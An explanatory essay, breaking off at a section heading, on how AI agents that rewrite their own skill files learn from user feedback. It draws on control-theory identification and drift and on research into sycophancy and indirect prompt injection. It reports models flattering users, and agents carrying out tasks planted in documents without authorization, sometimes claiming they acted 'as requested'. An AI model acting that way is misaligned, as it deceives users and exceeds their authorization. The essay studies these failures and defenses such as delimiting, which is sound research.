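When an editor's feedback is mostly approval, most of its examples are of successful work. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much an editor can learn from such examples. Their feedback came from automatic task checkers rather than users, and the checkers marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

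Liu and colleagues ran three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro) on five benchmarks. The tasks were answering questions from web snippets, answering questions from US Treasury bulletins, editing spreadsheets, solving advanced mathematics problems and reading scanned documents. DeepSeek's service did not accept the scanned pages, which left 14 pairings of model and benchmark. For each pairing, they ran the loop three times from the same skill file, showing the editor only successes in one run, only failures in another and both in the third, for a total of 42 runs.

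In each round the agent attempted 40 training tasks, or 36 in mathematics. The same model then acted as editor and proposed up to four changes to the skill file. A *validation gate* scored the edited file on separate tasks and rejected the changes if the score fell. A run lasted at most ten rounds. It ended early after five consecutive rounds of rejected or empty edits, or if there were no attempts of the required kind to show the editor.

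Of 388 candidate files, 55 (14%) set a new best score. Liu and colleagues counted a new best only if the text had changed, because an identical file can score differently when run twice. Most of the new bests came in the first four rounds. But an edited file had the best validation score in 11 settings, and six of those 11 files first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. In the other three settings, the original file scored best.

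| Feedback shown to the editor | Settings with a better validation score | Settings with a better test score | Settings where it produced the winning file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Failures only | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Successes only | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 winning files also did better than the original on a final test, by between 0.5 and 37.7 percentage points.

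On spreadsheet tasks, for example, failures helped because they revealed that the agent was writing formulas that left required cells empty. The editor that saw only failures added a procedure for writing the values, reopening the spreadsheet and checking the cells, and GPT-5.5's test score rose from 50.2% to 85.8%. The editor that saw only successes never produced an instruction file that scored higher than the original.

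An editor can also draw the wrong lesson from successes. In one mathematics run, DeepSeek's editor received eight correct solutions and derived a rule about choosing the strongest statement. It also told the agent to write out the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter. The validation score fell from 40% to 11.4%, and the gate rejected the file. The editor had no incorrect solutions for comparison, so it treated features the correct ones happened to share as the reason they succeeded.

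The zero in the table slightly understates how well successes-only feedback did. On the web-snippet questions, GPT-5.5's successes-only file lost by half a point, or one question, on a validation set of 200. With Gemini on the same benchmark, the successes-only file did better on the final test than the file the gate had selected. When Liu and colleagues extended that benchmark to eight models, successes-only feedback produced the winning file for two of them.

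A loop that receives mainly thanks from users would probably do worse than the successes-only runs. A checker had confirmed every success in those runs, whereas a user may thank an agent for work that contains an error. The runs also had a gate, which kept the bad mathematics rule from becoming the live instruction. If the result carries over to users, an owner should make sure that complaints reach the editor even when approval is plentiful.

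### Training on approval directly

OpenAI and Meta have both reported results from training models on users' approval. That training changed the models' weights rather than their instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that rewrite their own instructions.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy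 in check, but OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

The same kind of data then helped the update pass review. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company first edited the system prompt to limit the damage quickly while it prepared to restore the old model. It evidently expected instructions alone to have a sizable effect on sycophancy.

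The effect of approval is easier to isolate in Meta's experiment, because the versions differed only in how much weight training gave to approval. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts, users gave 9.7% more hearts and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more hearts and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

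The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original version to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two trained versions. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often react at the end of a chat. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both trained versions also ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

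Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts users gave. Poor prediction therefore does not explain why training on that score made the chatbot less helpful.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which such training increases agreement with false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains a language model to earn high rewards. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree. In the idealized theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training. The share of agreeing answers then changes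 by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Under weak training, this means that it rises when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If 30% of answers agree at first, and βr is 1 higher for every agreeing answer than for every correcting one, the share rises to 54%. If only 1% agree at first, it rises to less than 3%, so a model that reliably corrects the user is largely protected.

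The reward gap comes from comparisons in which a person chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the gap favors agreement when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are above zero. The average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time against 90% of corrections, but only 1% of the time against the other 10%. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement.

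Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For 30 to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models scored answers that agreed with the belief higher on average than answers that didn't. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where reward favored agreement and rarer on the others.

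That selection step changes no weights, so it is closer to an editor that drafts several skill files and keeps the one users like best. By analogy, any trait common among the best-liked files would spread, whether or not it improved the work. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people are more biased towards agreement when they rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. They have not tested this, but a personal agent's user is always rating answers to their own prompts.

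### What a written complaint adds

Many deployed feedback loops collect more than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When Lloyd corrected Warp's triage agent, the editor received the correct label and the reason for it. Written reactions are also more common than thumbs ratings. The average developer in the Google sample clicked a thumb about once every four months, but in nine weeks wrote about eight prompts expressing satisfaction or frustration.

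*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much more a written correction helps. A model introduced one error into each of a set of good answers and wrote three kinds of simulated user feedback about that error. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with and without the feedback, and a judge model checked whether the error was gone.

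| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Explaining the fix helped about three times as much as a bare "wrong". Even a bare "wrong" was better than a typical thumbs down, because it was always correct and referred to a single answer. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Those figures are less certain, because the judge's verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The experiment also tested repairs to one answer, not lasting changes to an agent's instructions.

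An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), concluded instead that feedback in real conversations is a noisy signal to learn from, after an automatic scorer preferred answers written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that result to the scorer. They asked a strong model to pick the better answer in real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had resolved the issue. It picked that answer 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. If an agent's owner used a similar judge to approve edits, it could reject the ones users had asked for.

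They also found that only 48% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such feedback is noise for a company training one model for everybody, but a single user's agent needs to learn from it.

A written complaint can still be wrong, and models are poor at telling when it is. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a correct answer 70.5% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it corrected itself 60.7% of the time after receiving a reference note with relevant evidence, but only 53.9% of the time when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. Training it to resist pressure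 on a fact-checking task reduced how often it abandoned correct answers by 32.9 points, but also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. An editor with the same weakness would rewrite a sound instruction because a user objected to it, and training the editor to resist pressure could cause it to ignore users who were right.

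## Why feedback gathered in use can leave causes mixed up

Even if a user rated every piece of an agent's work promptly and accurately, the ratings would cover only the actions that the agent's instructions led it to take. If those instructions always pair an action with the same circumstance, no number of ratings can separate the effect of the action from that of the circumstance.

Suppose an agent asks before acting on every client task and never asks on any other task, and approval of its client work is 20 points lower than approval of the rest. Client work may be harder, which lowers approval by 30 points, while asking raises it by 10. Or client work may make no difference, and asking lowers approval by 20. The agent should keep asking in the first case and stop in the second. Both explanations fit the log exactly, because client work and asking always occur together in it.

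Control engineers face the same difficulty in *closed-loop identification*, which means learning how a system behaves from data collected while a controller is acting on it. They often have to use such data. Some systems are unstable without a controller, and a separate experiment may cost too much, as Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*. The most common reason is probably that the data come from normal operation, according to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), which gives production plants and heating systems as examples. A deployed agent's log also records normal operation.

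### What a fixed rule hides

Write x for the present deviation from a target, u for the control and y for the next deviation:

y = a x + b u + noise

If the controller follows a fixed rule, u = −k x, then

y = (a − b k) x + noise

The data determine only a − b k, not a and b separately. With k = 1, the pairs a = 1, b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, b = 1 both give 0.5, so they fit any data equally well. In general, adding any number γ to b and γk to a leaves a − b k unchanged. The self-tuning regulator that settled on an estimate of 1.8 made this kind of error. Under its rule, k = 1.8, its false pair (1.8, 1) and the true pair (0.9, 0.5) both give 0.

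The pairs give different predictions once the rule changes. The table shows the share of a deviation that remains after one step. A minus sign means the deviation changes direction.

| Rule | If a = 1, b = 0.5 | If a = 1.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (no control) | 1 | 1.5 |
| k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k = 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

An engineer who has only ever used k = 1 cannot tell whether k = 3 would calm the system or make it unstable.

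Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through the same example and point out that knowing a would let an engineer find b from the data, but knowing k does not help. They also show that an engineer cannot check from the data alone whether the estimated model is the right one. If the maximum likelihood method cannot identify the system, no other method that uses the same measurements can. By analogy, a more capable editor could not extract the answer from the client log, although it might guess correctly from what it already knew about clients.

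Some methods give plainly wrong answers. A household heater runs hardest when the house is coldest, so a chart of heating against temperature seems to show that heating makes houses cold. Gustavsson and colleagues note that correlation methods that ignore the order of cause and effect can return the inverse of the controller's rule instead of a description of the system. An editor that only tallies which actions accompany complaints could make a similar mistake. If hard tasks draw more complaints and an agent asks questions only on those tasks, its questions will accompany complaints even when they prevent some.

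### Ways to separate the causes

One remedy is for the controller to add an outside signal v that does not depend on x, so that u = −k x + v. Sometimes u is then higher or lower than the rule requires, and the effect on y reveals b. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that this works for any feedback rule, provided there are as many independent outside signals as controls and each varies enough.

The other remedy is to switch between rules. Suppose the controller uses k = 1 for half the time and k = 2 for the rest. The data then give both a − b and a − 2b, and subtracting the second from the first gives b. The pairs (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 1) both give a − b = 0.5, but a − 2b is 0 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second.

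With several controls and no outside signal, the engineer needs at least 1 + (number of controls)/(number of outputs) different rules, so one control and one output require two rules. The count grows quickly when many controls share one output, as an agent's skills share one rating. If each of 17 skills adds a fixed amount to approval, an owner must try at least 18 combinations of skills to find all 17 effects.

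A rule can also supply the variation itself if it is complicated enough. If the controller reacts to the previous deviation, x₋, instead of the present one, the system follows y = a x − b k x₋ + noise, and we can estimate a and b k separately. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung derived the exact conditions for a fixed linear rule in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (1975). Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković extended the result to rules that are too simple in *Informative data*. They proved that, for common types of linear model, the variety required of the outside signal equals the rule's shortfall in complexity.

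Even so, data from normal operation is not inferior in principle. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström state in the 1977 journal version of their paper that the best test inputs may well require feedback. The 1976 paper shows why for a simple system whose output may vary only within a limit. The most accurate experiments on that system either add random variation to the minimum variance rule or divide the time equally between two rules. An experiment without feedback could be as accurate only in a special case. Gustavsson and colleagues suggest reducing the output's variation as far as present knowledge allows, then adding a test signal until the variation reaches the limit. According to Enqvist, the standard method, which chooses the model with the smallest prediction errors, finds the true system despite feedback if the data is informative and the model is flexible enough to describe both the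 system and its noise. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) brought the common versions of that method into one framework.

Each edit to an agent's instructions switches the agent from one rule to another, so a log that spans several versions may contain the contrast needed to tell causes apart. To use that contrast, the editor must read far enough back and know which version produced which work, and the agent's users and tasks must have stayed much the same. To get an outside signal, the owner would have to vary the agent's behavior on purpose, which is called probing.

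### Persistent and partial excitation

Engineers have a test for whether data vary enough to reveal every unknown. Put everything that multiplies an unknown into a list φ, so that in the example φ = (x, u) and the unknowns are (a, b). Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, define *persistent excitation* as the existence of positive numbers T, k₁ and k₂ such that, for every starting time t,

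k₁ I ≤ ∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ k₂ I

The integral runs from t to t + T, and I is the identity matrix. The upper bound only rules out data that grow without limit. The lower bound requires the integral of (cᵀφ)² over every window of length T to be at least k₁ for every unit vector c, so the data must keep varying in every direction.

A fixed rule fails the test. With k = 1, φ is always (x, −x), which has no component along (1, 1). The rival pairs (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 1) differ by (0.5, 0.5), which points in that direction.

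*Partial persistent excitation* replaces I in the formula with a projection matrix, which keeps some directions and removes the rest. Cao and colleagues give the example φ = (sin t, −sin t). If the unknowns are θ₁ and θ₂, each measurement is (θ₁ − θ₂) sin t, so the data determine the difference between them but not their sum. True values of 3 and 1 would produce the same measurements as 5 and 3. Cao and colleagues designed an estimator that, without noise, reduces its error to zero in the directions in which φ varies, but the data can't be used to correct its error in the other directions.

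They also proved that several estimators can together find all the unknowns if the others cover the directions each one lacks. Agents serving different users could in principle fill each other's gaps this way, but only if the unknowns were the same for every user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only about half of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

As with the self-tuning regulator, a controller can perform perfectly without the missing directions. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the estimation error into an excited part and an unexcited part. The paper's controller brings the system's deviation and the excited part to zero and leaves the unexcited part unchanged. The unexcited part does no harm at first because, by definition, it has not affected anything the system has done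 so far, but it may matter as soon as the system does something new.

Shen and colleagues also list weaker conditions, including *interval excitation*, which requires the data to vary in every direction during only one window and is enough for estimators that keep using old data. By the same reasoning, one informative week could be enough for an editor that remembered it, but the contrast would need to recur if the editor read only recent sessions.

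### Praise for authorized work

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a similar mix-up in agents that learn from praise. They studied *indirect prompt injection*, in which a third party places an instruction in a file or message and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. Other researchers had shown that attackers can make agents less safe by tampering with what the agents learn from, and Wang and colleagues asked whether ordinary, honest feedback could have the same effect.

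The agent was OpenClaw, and MetaClaw's editor wrote skills from each conversation. In the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a document and do the task it described, such as creating a file, sending a message or adding a colleague to a channel. The user followed a script, thanking the agent when the work was complete and otherwise naming what was missing. After twelve such conversations, the researchers froze the skills.

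In the test phase, the user asked only for the document's contents or a summary. Each document ended with a similar task that the user had not requested, and a second check showed whether the agent carried it out anyway. There were five kinds of task, with 40 test documents for each. The passages, file names and targets were new, so the agent could not simply repeat what it had done before.

Averaged over the five kinds of task, unauthorized execution rose by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest rise, from 4.7% to 53.5%. These figures come from one of three orders in which Wang and colleagues presented the learning conversations, and the other two orders gave quite different results.

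| Model | Before learning | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% | 39.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% | 16.7% | 39.2% |

The rate rose in all twelve cases, which is strong evidence that the effect is real, but its size is much less certain. The rise for GPT-OSS-120B ranged from 4.3 to 48.8 points, and some of that spread may come from randomness in the editor and agent rather than from the order. Wang and colleagues chose the orders before running the experiment, and the third, rather than the first, produced the largest average rise across the four models.

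After learning, the user's request had much less effect on whether the model carried out the embedded task. On the documents from the learning phase, GPT-OSS-120B initially carried out the task in 90.0% of cases when the user had asked for it and 11.1% when the user had not. After learning, those rates rose to 100% and 82.8%. In similar experiments, training the models' weights on the same kind of feedback also raised unauthorized execution, by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points in the first order.

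In one task, GPT-OSS-20B had to send a colleague a summary of an email. Learning raised its success rate from 44.2% to 97.5%, while the share of cases in which it also added someone to a channel without permission rose from zero to 62.5%. A user who rated only the summaries would have recorded a large improvement and could easily have missed the unauthorized additions.

The habit can also form quickly. Wang and colleagues tracked one skill library for Qwen3.8-27B as it grew. The rate of unauthorized execution reached 60.0% after three conversations and 77.5% after nine, and was still 77.5% after twelve.

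### What removed the habit

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues had the editor write new libraries for Qwen3.8-27B on the file-creation task, changing the conversations and feedback each time.

| Conversations the editor learned from | Unauthorized execution afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 12 in which the user asked for the task and praised the agent for doing it | 35.8% |
| The same 12 requests, but with criticism for doing the task | 0.0% |
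| 12 with praise for reading a file that contained no task | 0.0% |
| The 12 authorized tasks, plus 12 files that contained no task | 35.0% |
| The 12 authorized tasks, plus 12 files whose task the agent rightly left undone | 5.8% |

The last two rows each add twelve conversations in which the user asks the agent only to read a file and then praises the agent. The files contain the same passages in both rows, but those in the last row also contain a task. Doubling the amount of feedback therefore had almost no effect by itself. The rate fell when the added feedback included a case the editor had not seen, in which the file contained a task that the user had not asked the agent to do.

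The excitation condition explains this pattern. We can code each conversation as a row of three numbers: a constant 1, a 1 if the file contains a task (otherwise 0), and a 1 if the user authorized it (otherwise 0). A simple rule for acting multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products, so that a total of 1 means "do the task" and 0 means "leave it". An agent with weights (0, 1, 0) does any task it finds, while one with weights (0, 0, 1) acts only with authorization.

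| Conversation | Row | Any task found | Authorized tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task present, user asks for it | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| No task in the file | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Task present, user asks only to read | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The two rules' weights differ by (0, 1, −1). Multiplying that difference by the row (1, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 0) gives zero, so both rules give the same result for those conversations, and even a thousand of them would not help an editor choose between them. The row (1, 1, 0) gives 1, so in this simplified model one reliable example of that kind would be enough to choose.

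Wang and colleagues call the failure *authorization conflation* and do not use control terms. Applying the excitation condition to it is an inference, since a library of English skills is not a set of three weights. Lack of excitation explains why the feedback did not correct the false rule, but not why the editor wrote it. Before learning, the agent already left unauthorized tasks alone, and it completed 11 of the 12 authorized tasks during learning, so it needed almost no correction. An estimator that responds only to errors would hardly have changed, and Shen and colleagues' method would have left the unexcited part as it was. MetaClaw's editor instead wrote new skills after nearly every success. Another of its libraries for the same model and task contained 34 skills from twelve conversations, close to the maximum of three per conversation.

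The comparison between 35.0% and 5.8% is also less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested each library 120 times, so each library's rate is fairly precise. But they report only one library per condition, and libraries vary a great deal. In the three main runs with the same model, kind of task and kind of praise, the rates of unauthorized execution were 0%, 95.0% and 62.5%. The 29-point difference could therefore be due to chance, and ruling that out would require several libraries per condition.

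Even if the remedy works as well as it seems to, ordinary use may rarely provide it. Files containing tasks the user did not request are common enough, since many emails ask somebody to do something. But the simulated user praised the agent every time it left such a task alone, while a real user has little reason to rate a plain summary. However, the praise did not have to mention the task; the scripted message only thanked the agent for reading the file and reporting its contents, as the user had asked.

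### When the editor fills the gap

The same editor sometimes kept the condition that it could not have learned from the feedback. Four of the 60 libraries in the main experiment included a rule to check with the user before acting on an instruction found in a document, such as "ask for confirmation unless the user already explicitly authorized it." With these libraries, the agent carried out no unauthorized tasks and completed between 94.4% and 100% of the authorized ones. The twelve conversations behind each library contained no unauthorized task, so the rule must have come largely from what the editor's model, GPT-5.2, already knew. This prior knowledge played the same role as knowing a in the equation y = a x + b u.

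An owner should not count on this. Unauthorized execution rose with 43 of the 60 libraries, none of which contained such a rule. It did not rise with 13 other libraries that lacked the rule, so the model reading the skills can sometimes supply the missing condition too.

Reading the skills for bad rules would not catch every problem. One of Qwen3.8-27B's libraries put six skills into the prompt, all about the format or tone of replies. None contained an instruction to carry out tasks found in files, but all six included examples in which the agent had done so. With these skills in the prompt, the agent carried out 45.0% of unauthorized tasks.

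A condition can also appear in the wrong part of a skill. Wang and colleagues collected seven skills that directed the agent to carry out instructions it found, and MetaClaw placed four of them in the prompt. Three of the four listed a user request for such tasks as a condition, but their step-by-step procedures did not include a check for it. With those four skills, Qwen3.8-27B carried out harmful instructions in 119 of 162 tests, compared with 1 of 162 without any skills. The agent had never practiced most of the actions, such as deleting files and cancelling meetings. Wang and colleagues had chosen the skills because they directed the agent to act, and had picked the instructions after trying each candidate once, so the result shows what can happen but does not measure how often it would.

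### Marking documents as data

Wang and colleagues also tried a standard defense called *delimiting*. The program puts marker lines around everything a tool returns, such as the text of a file. A note at the end of the system prompt tells the agent to treat text between the markers as data and not to follow instructions in it unless the user has asked it to. The original defense lacks this exception, so it would stop the agent from doing tasks its user had authorized.

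On Qwen3.8-27B with the library of 34 skills, delimiting reduced unauthorized execution from 97.5% to 47.5%, and the agent still completed every authorized task. The researchers had expected the defense to remove nearly all of the rise in unauthorized execution, because skills change only the prompt, not the model's own judgment.

The note states the condition that was missing from the feedback, and it comes after the skills in the prompt. But it failed almost half the time, evidently because the skills still contained instructions to act. When the note worked, the agent pointed out that the task came from the file and asked whether the user wanted it done. When it failed, the agent reported that it had created the file "as requested", although the user had asked only what the document said.

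## Drift when feedback carries little information

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested formed a bad habit even though they received feedback after every conversation. In ordinary use, an agent may go weeks without a rating while an editor that runs on a schedule keeps changing its instructions. Adaptive controllers also go through periods when their measurements carry little information. Their estimates can then drift for a long time with no visible loss of performance, until the controller suddenly fails.

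### How small disturbances move an estimate

Take a system with one unknown number, θ. The engineer measures an input w and an output

y = w θ + d

where d is a disturbance that nobody measures. Let θ be 1, and suppose w is only 0.01 while d is 0.04. The output is then 0.05, exactly what a system with θ = 5 and no disturbance would produce. An estimator that reduces its prediction error therefore moves towards 5, and the error shrinks to zero as it gets there. If w later jumps to 10, the estimate predicts an output of 50, but the real output is about 10.

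*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that an arbitrarily small disturbance can carry an estimate to any value the designer allows. Let θ be the true value and w the signal that multiplies it in the data. For any false value θ₀, the disturbance d = w(θ₀ − θ) makes the data fit θ₀ perfectly, and d is small if w is small enough. The later error depends on how far the estimate has moved and how large w becomes, not on the size of the disturbance. The proof covers every estimator that adapts at a limited speed and would find the true values from noise-free, persistently exciting data, so switching to another update formula of that kind doesn't help.

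This is a worst case, because the disturbance has to follow w closely for a long time, which random noise would rarely do. But parts of the system that the designer left out of the model respond to the system's inputs, and Tsakalis shows that they can have the same effect.

The system can also change while the estimate stays the same. If w is zero for a month, θ can change from 1 to 5 without affecting the output, and Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to the change. Similarly, an agent's notes on writing to clients may be correct in March and wrong by June if the user's firm changes its rules and the agent writes to no clients in between.

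Making each update smaller does not always prevent drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved that estimates can drift even when the data are persistently exciting and the gain is as small as the designer likes. The cause is a response that lags too far behind the signal. Suppose an error in the setting reaches the measured output through a transfer function H, which describes how the system delays and scales signals of each frequency. For a single setting, slow adaptation is stable if

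Σ (signal energy at frequency ω) × Re H(jω) > 0

Re H, the real part of H, is negative at frequencies where the response is more than a quarter of a cycle out of step, and there the average update moves the setting the wrong way. With H(s) = 1/(s + 1)², for example, the real part is 0.48 at a frequency of 0.5 and −0.12 at a frequency of 2. If the signal contains only these two frequencies, adaptation is stable as long as the component at 2 has less than four times the energy of the component at 0.5. Above that ratio the setting drifts, and a smaller gain only slows the drift. An owner who limits the size of each edit may therefore slow the drift without stopping it.

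### From drift to a burst

A controller's estimates can drift unnoticed through a long quiet period until its settings make the loop unstable. The sudden spell of bad behavior that follows is called *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) shows that several widely used estimation algorithms can behave this way.

Annaswamy and Fradkov explain Anderson's example, in which a controller has to hold the output at 1. It applies u = −θ₁ y + θ₂ and adjusts the settings θ₁ and θ₂ as it runs. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, as in the earlier self-tuning regulator, the system follows

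y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5 θ₁) y(t) + 0.5 θ₂

The output can stay at 1 whenever θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.2, so infinitely many pairs of settings seem to work perfectly.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Control while the output is 1 | Share of a deviation left after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | −1.1 |

At first the output stays at 1 while small disturbances shift the settings. A shift from one row of the table to another leaves the control at 0.2, so measurements taken at an output of 1 cannot correct it. The loop becomes unstable once θ₁ passes 3.8. At θ₁ = 4, each deviation changes sign and grows by 10% per step, so a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 within 50 steps. These wide swings in the output give the estimator the varied data it lacked. The estimator then moves the settings back to a stable pair, the output returns to 1, and the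 cycle repeats.

Tsakalis simulated this sequence with an adaptive controller whose ideal response to the output y was −y. For 85 units of time, the reference signal was weak and a disturbance of −5y acted on the system. The controller's response drifted from −y towards +4y, because +4y and the disturbance add up to the ideal −y, and the output followed its target closely. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference signal grew. Without the disturbance, a response of +4y makes a deviation grow about 55-fold per unit of time. The output burst before the controller recovered, and it burst again each time the cycle repeated.

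An agent could fail in the same way if somebody quietly corrects its work. Suppose a colleague fixes any wrong addresses in the agent's outgoing emails. The user never complains about addresses, so the instruction to check them seems unnecessary and the editor eventually deletes it. The errors reach clients when the colleague goes on holiday.

### Wind-up

Forgetting old data makes a sudden reaction more likely. The self-tuning regulator's matrix P measures how uncertain its estimates are. If the new data contain no information, the update for P reduces to

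P(t) = P(t−1) / λ

With the forgetting factor λ at 0.98, P grows by about 2% per step while φ is zero. After 100 steps it is 1/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5 times, its original size. This growth is called *wind-up*, and it makes the regulator react to its next informative measurement almost 7.5 times as strongly as before. In the simplest case, with one unknown, P settles at 0.02 while φ = 1 and then grows if φ is zero for a while.

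| Steps without information | P | Share of the next prediction error added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 200 | 1.14 | 54% |
| 300 | 8.57 | 90% |

After 300 empty steps, the estimate jumps almost all the way to the value implied by the next measurement, even if that measurement is mostly noise. With several unknowns, P grows only in the directions about which the data carry no information. Good performance can cause wind-up, because a regulator that keeps its output close to zero produces very little data.

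An editor that reads only recent sessions may have a similar weakness. If the last 30 days contain 40 comments, one odd complaint is a small part of the evidence. In a month with no other comments, the same complaint is the only evidence, and the editor may rewrite a whole passage because of it.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

When a controller has no information, only disturbances move its estimates, but a language model that rewrites instructions changes them each time it runs, even without a disturbance.

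In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models each rewrite expert-written skill files thirty times in a row. Each time, the model saw the current version and a one-sentence description of the topic, and was told to find problems and improve the file. It saw no tasks, results or ratings. Each model then worked as an agent with its own rewritten files, so it could benefit if it had adapted them to suit itself. Automatic checks scored the work.

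On SkillsBench, a set of 87 multi-step tasks such as data analysis and office work, the average pass rate was 7.1 percentage points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after thirty. All six models ended between 10.3 and 23.0 points below their starting scores. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill file. On medical calculations, they reduced it from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored with no file.

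In sixteen repeats of the SkillsBench comparison with one model, the rewritten files did worse every time, so chance cannot explain the decline. But telling an editor to improve a file thirty times in a row is a harsh test. An editor allowed to leave the file unchanged might do much less damage.

The losses were larger for documents that resemble a service agent's system prompt. Two of the models rewrote the policies of an airline and a retailer, then handled 164 customer service tasks from a benchmark. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%.

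To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skill files on each topic without seeing the expert's version. These files show the model's *prior*, or what it would write anyway. They then split the expert files into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and used one of the models to judge which items survived with their full meaning.

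On average across the three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that the model had included in all ten of its own files survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items it had included in none of them. When two other models repeated the judgments on part of the data, the gaps were also large.

On SkillsBench, the first rewrite removed 49.5% of the items outside the prior, and 81.3% were gone after thirty rewrites. Later rewrites each removed an average of about 3.4% of the remaining items. Of the items lost in the first rewrite, 6% were present again at the end, compared with 30% of those lost later.

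Most of what an agent learns about a particular user is outside any model's prior. For example, no model would guess that a certain client wants the invoice number in the subject line. If the result carries over to notes about users, an editor that tidies them without feedback will tend to remove what the user taught the agent and keep general advice that the model would follow anyway. Switching to a different model as editor might not help much, because 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with the 48% expected by chance.

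### Putting the lost items back

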